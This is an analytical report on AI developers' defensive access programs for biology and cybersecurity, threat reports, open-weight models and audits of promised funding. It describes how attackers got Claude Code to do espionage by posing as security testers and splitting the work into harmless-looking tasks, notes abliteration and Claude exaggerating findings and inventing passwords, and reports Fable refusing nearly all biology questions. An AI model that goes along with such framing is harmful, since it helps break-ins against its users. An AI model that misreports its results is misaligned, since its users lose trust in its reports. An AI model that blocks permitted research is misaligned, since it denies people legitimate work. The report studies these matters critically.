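A test on Chrome's V8 engine gives a rough idea of how much a restricted model adds. Quartz reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws, the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Only 10 of the 55 were missed by every other model in the test. Withholding the cyber model from the public may therefore have done little harm to ordinary defenders, but it also did little to hinder any attacker who could get the general model to do the same work.

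## Biodefense as a reason for access to biology capabilities

AI developers also cite biodefense as a reason to give scientists access to powerful biology models. Biodefense is the protection of people against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The argument differs from the one for software because biological defenses take longer to reach people. Google can send most Chrome users a patch within days, but a new vaccine needs laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing, and then people have to agree to take it.

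### Why biological defenses are slow

OpenAI conceded in its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December. A model that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time between sequence and authorization. AI might have helped more with the earlier research into related viruses that the design relied on.

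Biodefense also depends on public money, and a better model can't make up for a hospital's lost funding. Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the US president's 2027 budget request would cut the federal preparedness agency's funding by $356 million and end a program that prepares hospitals for emergencies, but would spare work on vaccines and treatments.

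Some defenses are closer to a software patch. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can quickly update the software they use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the share of suppliers that screen matters as much as the quality of the software. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening mandatory.

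### Hardening and offset in biology

The delay weakens the hardening argument for a broad release. In an invented example, the chance of a deliberate pandemic is 0.4% a year, and giving everyone a model raises it to 0.5%. Defenders use the model to build a detection system, which takes three years and then reduces the harm from any attack by 30%. For the first three years, expected harm is a quarter higher than without the release. After that it is an eighth lower, but this reduction takes six more years to offset the early increase.

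If vetted defenders could build the same system while the developer kept the model from attackers, expected harm would not rise early on and would fall by 30% after three years. The case for restricted access is therefore stronger when defenses are slow to take effect.

There are two good objections to this example. A detection system would also catch natural outbreaks, which are much more common than attacks, so the savings could come sooner. The need for laboratories and materials also slows attackers, although they don't need clinical trials or a regulator's approval.

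OpenAI's action plan relies mainly on the head-start argument, with trusted partners building the defenses. A lead of a few months might be long enough to improve DNA screening, but it is probably too short to develop a vaccine.

Any medical benefit can count in the offset argument. If the attack in the example would kill 10 million people, the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so new medicines could plausibly save more than 10,000. But if the attack could kill a billion people, new medicines would have to save a million a year to offset the risk. Nobody has reliable figures for the expected deaths or the lives saved.

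Even with favorable figures, the offset argument only weakly supports public release. Most people who develop drugs work for organizations that an AI developer can vet, so restricted access would preserve much of the benefit.

### The first protections, in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 standards with Claude Opus 4, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The standards covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Anthropic acted because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats.

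OpenAI followed on June 18 with *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which said the company expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It planned to give the public general explanations of sensitive topics while withholding step-by-step laboratory help.

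In the same post, OpenAI promised access to greater capabilities for vetted institutions and a biodefense summit in July. It therefore presented restrictions for the public and access for defenders as parts of one policy. It also acknowledged that its tests of dangerous capabilities relied on assumptions that were hard to check.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in biology. It then offered selected institutions a less restricted service. The company acknowledged on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page that the standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. The program allowed more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocked help with weapons.

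### The models and money of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, in April 2026. In May it launched a program to sponsor access for developers of biodefense tools and opened the model to selected US government and allied partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* named four early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops DNA screening
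- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development

Much of what followed supported science in general. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), eligible organizations worldwide could get GPT-Rosalind from September. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university scientists. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also announced more than $125 million in grants for health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explained in *Public Data for Health* that they expected many remaining medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as better models.

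In August, Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also support research into preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons.

Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August, along with credits of up to $50,000 per project. But biologists and chemists on these plans could use only Opus-class models for professional work, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explained. Applications for the credits also go through a biosecurity assessment.

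The largest commitment specifically to biodefense came in October, when the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect new threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the government would provide £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. As much as two-thirds of the total is therefore not cash and can't pay for a laboratory building or a clinical trial.

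Google's commitment to the lab is looser. Google DeepMind will join research projects and "may" provide Gemini and its science models, according to Stan.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: access for vetted institutions | Kept, through the special access program and then GPT-Rosalind |
| OpenAI, May 2026: sponsored access for biodefense developers | Begun with a first group of partners |
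| OpenAI, June 2026: measure defensive outcomes and share findings | The October document for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists benefit tests only in drug chemistry, genomics and applied research |
| Anthropic, June 2026: a biology access program | Kept; the first participants had joined by August 27 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026: up to £200 million in support for the UK lab | Too early to judge; the announcement gave no start date |

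The third promise will be hard to enforce because the action plan sets no deadlines or numerical targets. The plan does say that policymakers need measurements that separate promising demonstrations from "validated progress", and this is a good standard for OpenAI's own program.

### How vetted biologists get access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. R&D World reported in September that only invited US organizations could join. By November, life-science researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

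In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The program instead offers other models with relaxed safeguards. Approval for cyber work doesn't automatically cover biology. IntuitionLabs notes that Mythos 5.1 kept its restrictions on dual-use biology.

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This could help it spot someone who spreads a dangerous project over several sessions, but a drug company may not want an outside firm to store its unpublished research.

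The nearest OpenAI counterpart is Trusted Access for Biology Research, which gives approved organizations fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to verify their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must have controls against misuse by their own staff, with a named person in charge, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

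The approved uses include vaccine development and biosecurity, but also "life-sciences diligence", such as an investor's review of a biotechnology company. As with Anthropic's cyber program, admission does not by itself show that a user's work is defensive.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate tier with a more specialized model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, with trusted access as its "primary safeguard". The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. OpenAI uses automated systems to block suspicious answers from its widely available models in real time, but does not do this for GPT-Rosalind.

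This design depends heavily on trusting the people inside approved organizations. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before any trial. Identity and employment checks would not have excluded someone in that position, so OpenAI's requirements for internal monitoring are at least as important as its admission checks.

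### What Fable still blocks

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. The testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic cited progress in life-science research as a potential benefit of models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but most of that benefit was unavailable to the public.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained why it released the model with nearly all biology work blocked. Its tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Legitimate work can also look dangerous. For example, scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from research on toxic snake venom. Improving the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or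 months, and the broad block let Anthropic release the model for other work in the meantime.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter, which reduced biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks. Pogorelec reported that it produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the number of blocks did not change between the August update and Fable 5.1, this reduction and the August one would together leave about 9% of the original number. However, a large drop in blocks does not necessarily mean that vaccine researchers get more help.

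Independent testing suggests that at least one Anthropic model still often refuses harmless questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, repeatedly tests models with 542 prompts written by specialists. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, though the model still failed to answer about four in ten.

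### Evidence of science and evidence of defense

There is good evidence that AI can speed up parts of biological research. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Claude models designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets in laboratory tests. Such proteins can be a starting point for drugs, but Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that much of drug development depends more on policy and operations than on scientific capability.

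An automated laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-5 cut the cost of one way of making proteins by about 40%, though Buntz cautioned that the figure measured the whole system, including robots and human help. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes a real bottleneck, but faster review shortens a drug program only if other work was waiting for it.

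| Evidence | Benefit to science | Bearing on biodefense |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets | Faster early drug design | Could help find treatments, which would still need trials |
| Protein production about 40% cheaper | Cheaper experiments | Could reduce the cost of some tests and treatments |
| Document review 89% faster | Less paperwork in drug development | Could save time if review is holding up an emergency product |
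| Fourth Eon's tests of GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening | Little | Direct, but at launch the company described only a plan |
| CEPI's use of GPT-Rosalind for vaccines | Faster vaccine research | Direct, but at launch OpenAI gave no results |

There is little public evidence of actual defense against biological threats, and it consists mostly of partners' plans. It would rate grade 1 or 2 on the scale used earlier for software. Fourth Eon's chief scientist was excited to test GPT-Rosalind, and a director at Livermore said the work "may help" preparedness. These statements are reasonable for the start of a project, but they don't show that the work has made anyone safer.

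OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and counts this as a beneficial capability. The same system card lists other tests of laboratory troubleshooting as measures of risk, so a higher score can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also scored below GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting, because OpenAI had not specifically trained it in virology. The lower score is reassuring about misuse, but weakness in virology is a drawback for a biodefense program, since many pandemic threats are viruses. Approved scientists may still find GPT-Rosalind-5.5 more useful than GPT-5.5 if GPT-5.5 would refuse their questions.

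On May 17, 2026, the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz reported that the strain had no licensed vaccine. CEPI got access to GPT-Rosalind the same month, so the outbreak is a practical test of the model's defensive benefit. CEPI could provide much better evidence of that benefit by recording which decisions the model changed, how many days each change saved and whether a vaccine reached trials sooner as a result.

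### Disagreement among researchers

SecureBio divides its test prompts into three groups. It argues that everyone should benefit from ordinary biology, that verified researchers should have access to potentially risky biomedical topics, and that developers should keep closed a narrow set of topics that could lead to catastrophe. Vetting lets useful work on the potentially risky topics continue without giving the same help to everyone.

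Faster vaccine research may not provide enough protection. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-founded SecureBio, argued that someone could release a virus in several travel hubs at once, and that it could spread too quickly for even a vaccine developed in 100 days. He put more weight on keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading, detecting outbreaks early and giving essential workers reliable protective equipment. The paper predates these access programs and does not reject AI for defense, but its argument suggests that developers overstate the case for access if they rely mainly on vaccines.

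A related criticism comes from drug discovery. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano argued in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: what is realistic, what are illusions?* (2021) that better decisions about which drugs to test matter more than faster or cheaper early research. A model that produces ten times as many candidates may mostly create more work for laboratories if it can't predict which ones will work in people. AI has improved greatly since then, but clinical trials still take time.

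Supporters of AI biodefense can reply that vaccines are only part of the plan. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier means officials face a quarter as many cases when they respond. OpenAI's action plan also includes early warning, respiratory protection and cleaner air, which would help against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. I find this the most convincing form of the biodefense argument. However, it is a better reason to fund equipment and monitoring, and to give the teams running them a capable model, than to release that model to everyone.

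## Threat reports as an argument for closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish threat reports, which describe how criminals, spies and propagandists misused their models and how the companies responded. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators usually detect suspicious activity, then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they are. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve safeguards.

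These reports support an argument for closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) pointed out that the developer of such a model can see how people use it and can change, limit or withdraw it. A developer loses that power once it publishes a model's weights, and users can then remove the trained refusals, a practice called abliteration.

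The argument from threat reports is about safeguards, so it can support the claim that a closed release is less risky than an open one. It can't show that releasing a closed model is better than withholding it, because the reported cases involve people misusing models the developer had released.

### The main reports of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024, many of them about scams and covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, including fake job schemes and comment spam. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covered cases including romance scams and a Chinese influence operation.

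Google can also draw on investigations by Mandiant, its business that helps organizations respond to break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" that.

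Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to biological misuse. In one case, Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and to rebuild it until it went unnoticed.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic would probably have found few cases on either model even if its monitoring were poor. Fable had been public only since June and passes many cyber requests to an Opus model, and few people had access to Mythos.

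### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

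The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

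Anthropic then asked why it should keep releasing models that people could misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyze data from the case. The investigators' use of Claude is weak evidence of a defensive benefit, since the investigation was necessary only because someone had misused Claude.

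#### What security researchers found missing

Critics objected above all that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that other organizations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who listed other things that such reports usually include:

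- the attackers' techniques, matched to a standard catalog called MITRE ATT&CK
- the tools they used
- advice for organizations that might be at risk

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's account with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that a China-linked group was using AI, but its account included indicators that others could check.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers' techniques were all standard and detectable with existing defenses. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well.

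Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, so both companies had an interest in the argument. LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that the campaign was invented or exaggerated.

#### Later replies and confirmation

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He acknowledged that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

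In December 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic described the case under oath to Congress. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that the attackers kept Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays, and that their targets and methods of hiding also pointed to China.

Anthropic answered part of the criticism seven months late, in June 2026, when it released more technical detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the campaign to 30 techniques in the MITRE catalog and described one of the break-ins. Claude had exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected access keys from the victim's cloud systems and used them to reach other machines.

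MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalog, later added an entry for the campaign and attributed it to a "likely" China-linked group. The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is weak independent confirmation. A statement from a victim would be much stronger evidence.

#### What the case shows about closed models

Graham argued directly for closed models in written testimony. Because the attackers "had to use our systems", Anthropic could detect and stop them and then warn the government. Graham used this to argue for limits on AI chip exports to China, since Anthropic would not see attacks that used Chinese models.

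The case does show that a developer can discover a campaign that its victims may have missed. But the attackers may not have needed Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group that wanted secrecy would probably have built its own system, and suggested that this one may have wanted publicity. If so, the campaign is a poor guide to how often Anthropic would catch attackers who tried to hide.

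Detection was also fairly slow. Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent another ten days finding and banning accounts, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks. In a case from the September 2026 report, criminals were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A ban weeks later can stop further attacks and lead to useful warnings, but it can't prevent a theft like that one.

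### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It is hard to judge from this number how well Anthropic's monitoring works, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed. Anthropic caught most of them if there were 1,000 in all, but only about 2% if there were 40,000.

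The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to analyze, so the sample probably overrepresents attackers who used Claude heavily or hid their purpose badly.

A change in the number of bans is just as hard to interpret. If a developer bans 400 accounts one year and 800 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at finding it.

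The study's main trend is a rise in the share of accounts that Anthropic's scoring system rated medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that attackers were becoming more dangerous, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could explain the whole rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. This could happen without any change in attackers' behavior if higher-risk accounts became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, but Anthropic improved its detection of autonomous attacks after the espionage campaign, early in the second period.

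#### Attackers who move elsewhere

A ban also doesn't show that an attack stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described China-linked users who seemed to have used models from both OpenAI and another American lab. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company said it was increasingly finding attackers who used several models. One operation, probably Russian, had come back after an earlier ban.

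When a developer bans such a user, the user loses only the advantage that model had over the next best one they can get. If they switch to an open-weight model, no developer can see the attack any longer. A developer could then report less misuse even though the number of attacks had stayed the same.

Attackers can also get around identity checks by using other people's accounts, because the check verifies the account's owner. In September 2026, Anthropic described criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

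A developer that can monitor its model may still miss problems. A letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar described incidents during Anthropic's own model tests. The earliest happened in April 2026. Anthropic had records of the tests all along but didn't notice the incident for about three months, until it reviewed the records after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents didn't involve customer misuse, so they are only weak evidence of how often Anthropic misses attackers.

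### How outsiders could test the reports

The simplest improvement is to publish indicators of compromise. This can warn attackers that someone has found them, but a developer can share the indicators privately first and publish them once the attackers have moved on. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for the Russian espionage case. WDBO noted that the report also contained samples of malicious code and prompts.

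That case also has some outside support, because two months earlier Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. This makes Anthropic's account much easier to check than its report on the Chinese campaign.

Indicators can confirm that an attack happened, but not how many others the developer missed. To help estimate that number, an outside team could open accounts without telling the developer's investigators and use them to attack test networks built for the purpose. If the developer caught 60 of 100 planted attackers, its detection rate for that kind of attack would be about 60%, plus or minus ten percentage points. If it had also banned 600 real attackers, the total number of real attackers would probably be between about 870 and 1,200.

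This estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the planted ones. Skilled spies are probably harder to catch, so the team should imitate several kinds of attacker and report a separate rate for each. It should also record how long each detection took.

An auditor could instead examine a random sample of accounts that the developer had not banned. Suppose a service has 10 million such accounts, and the auditor finds three malicious ones in a sample of 10,000. The best estimate would be 3,000 missed accounts, with a plausible range of about 600 to 8,800. This range is wide but far more informative than a count of bans. The audit would need strict privacy rules, because the auditor would be reading innocent customers' work.

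Investigations of real break-ins offer a third check. If incident responders identified 50 attacks that used a particular model, and its developer had already banned the attackers in 30 of them, the developer's detection rate for those attacks would be 60%. Google is well placed to publish such a figure because it runs both Gemini and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Its most recent report, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, already covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' AI tools.

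### The case for open-weight models in defense

Defenders have good reasons to want a model that its developer can't monitor. A bank or weapons maker may be unwilling to send its source code to an AI company, particularly one that stores customers' data to look for misuse. It can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines to search the code for flaws. The license for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exempts internal use from its commercial conditions, according to TechInformed.

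Nobody can deny defenders access to an open-weight model, either. A volunteer who can't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access could use one to build the exploit that proves a flaw is serious. Nor can anyone withdraw the model later, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

The privacy advantage mainly benefits large organizations, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. Few volunteers own machines that can run it, so most would have to use a smaller model or rent access from a hosting company, which could see their code and ban them.

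Open weights also allow research without a developer's permission. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes some fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The result gives Mozilla a strong reason to shorten the delay. It also shows that an attacker with a modest budget could do the same, and that no developer could see the attack or ban the attacker.

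#### How far open models trail

The closed-model argument is strongest when attackers can't get an equally good open model. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The British estimate mentioned earlier, four to seven months, was down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

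These estimates suggest how long a developer can observe attackers before they can switch to equally capable open models. If open models were six to ten months behind in September 2025, attackers could have downloaded a model as capable as that month's best closed one starting sometime between about March and July 2026. A group repeating the Chinese campaign today would not need Claude. It might still prefer a newer closed model, but it would then run a risk of discovery that it could avoid by using an open one.

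Uren (2026) went too far in concluding that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. A lead of several months also helps defenders who patch quickly.

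The safeguards on open models are a bigger concern. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits in the same tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The UK institute warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

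### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer of open-weight models can still reduce a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training.

| Version | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
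|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the change | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The change doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 48 points of its 57.5-point gain over Kimi K3, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The lower success rate is also less useful than it looks, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again.

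Removing training material has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves no hidden skill for a user to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed biological-threat material from a model's initial training, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to retrain it on the missing knowledge. That may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training, so it probably still has whatever Kimi K3 learned earlier. A score of 81% also leaves plenty of skill for an attacker to use without retraining.

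Moonshot's method affects attackers and defenders equally. Anthropic can block exploit-writing for the public and allow it for a vetted testing firm, but Moonshot had to choose one level of ability for everyone. Any defender who needs a working exploit to persuade a maintainer also gets the weaker model.

When Moonshot announced the scores, Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone with the hardware test the released model. Outsiders would also need the version from before the change to verify the 90.5% or the size of the reduction.

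## Checking whether promised defensive programs were delivered

Developers often announce defensive programs with promises of money, reports or wider access. These promises are among the easiest claims in a launch post to check, because donations have recipients and reports have dates. Even so, only a few of the main software-security promises from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can be conclusively checked against public records.

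### How to audit a promise

Checking a promise starts with recording its exact wording, date, amount and any deadline, because small words can change what a developer owes. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic committed "up to $100M" in usage credits in one paragraph and "$100M" in another. Giving out $20 million would satisfy the first wording but not the second. Saving a copy of the page also helps, because companies edit their pages. Anthropic later added a note about new access tiers above the original text.

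The next step is to find a measure of delivery, preferably from someone outside the company. For example, a recipient can confirm a donation, and a customer can confirm that a product is available.

The next step is to separate what the developer announced, what it spent, what people used and what they achieved. For example, a developer might announce $10 million in credits and grant $6 million. Recipients might use $3 million before the rest expires, and maintainers might accept 200 fixes as a result. The developer could truthfully mention a $10 million program and 200 fixes in the same sentence, even though recipients used only $3 million in credits to produce those fixes.

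In the table, "impossible to tell" means that the public record doesn't settle the question. It doesn't mean that the developer broke its word.

| Promise | Date and terms | Public record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: $1 million in cybersecurity grants | 2023; no end date | 28 funded projects by March 2025 | Partly delivered |
| OpenAI: free Aardvark scans for some open-source projects | October 2025; no number or end date | One maintainer described an OpenAI scan | Impossible to tell |
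| OpenAI: $10 million in API credits | February 2026; no deadline | Four named recipients, two of which confirmed their grants | Partly delivered |
| OpenAI: trusted access for thousands of people and hundreds of teams | April 2026; no deadline | A target, which is not a count of people admitted | Impossible to tell |
| Anthropic: up to $100 million in usage credits | April 2026; lasts for the "research preview" | Some credits granted, no total used | Partly delivered |
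| Anthropic: $4 million for open-source security | April 2026; paid at launch | Recipients confirmed it | Delivered |
| Anthropic: public report on Glasswing | April 2026; due by July 6 | An update on May 22 with few details of partners' fixes | Partly delivered, ahead of time |
| Anthropic: recommendations for security practice | April 2026; no deadline | Brief general advice in May | Impossible to tell |
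| Anthropic: help for maintainers through Alpha-Omega | May 2026; no sum or deadline | A partnership announcement | Impossible to tell |
| Anthropic: about 150 more Glasswing organizations | June 2026; no deadline | No full list, though some members announced themselves | Partly delivered |
| Anthropic: $35 million in credits for open-source security | August 2026; recipients due "in the coming weeks" | An announcement without recipients | Impossible to tell |
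| Anthropic: Mythos for more vetted defenders | August 2026; "coming weeks" | New access tiers on October 6 | Delivered |
| Google: technical papers on CodeMender | October 2025; "coming months" | No titles or dates to check against | Impossible to tell |
| Google: CodeMender for all developers | October 2025; a hope, with no date | A preview for cloud customers since July 2026 | Partly delivered |

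### Anthropic's donations and credits

The $4 million in donations is the best-documented promise in the table. Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects. The other $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced its gift on the day Glasswing launched, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists both donations. Evidence that the money was given doesn't show what it achieved. Apache's share also supports infrastructure and community work, so only part of it may go toward fixing flaws.

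These donations are easy to confuse with others. Three weeks earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in joint grants from seven funders, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage that money too. Anthropic also gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million, the same sum Apache received. The Python gift is a good model for an auditable promise because it has a named recipient, a fixed amount, a two-year term and a stated purpose, which includes protecting Python users from tampered software packages. At the end of the term, anyone can ask the foundation what it did with the money.

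The $100 million in credits is much harder to track. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had given credits to the open-source security foundations in Glasswing, so it had delivered at least some of them. But at the start of December, Anthropic's program page still described the $100 million as a commitment and gave no figure for the amount used. Equal shares would be about $2 million for each of the original 50 or so organizations, or $500,000 for each of the roughly 200 after the June expansion. But Anthropic did not promise equal shares, and a few large companies could have used most of the credits.

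Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega is supposed to help maintainers sort through bug reports, which is the right problem to address. But the May announcement gave no budget, staffing level or target. By then, Alpha-Omega was already due to benefit from the April donation and the joint grants. If it hired two people to review reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the partnership, the donation or the grants had paid for them.

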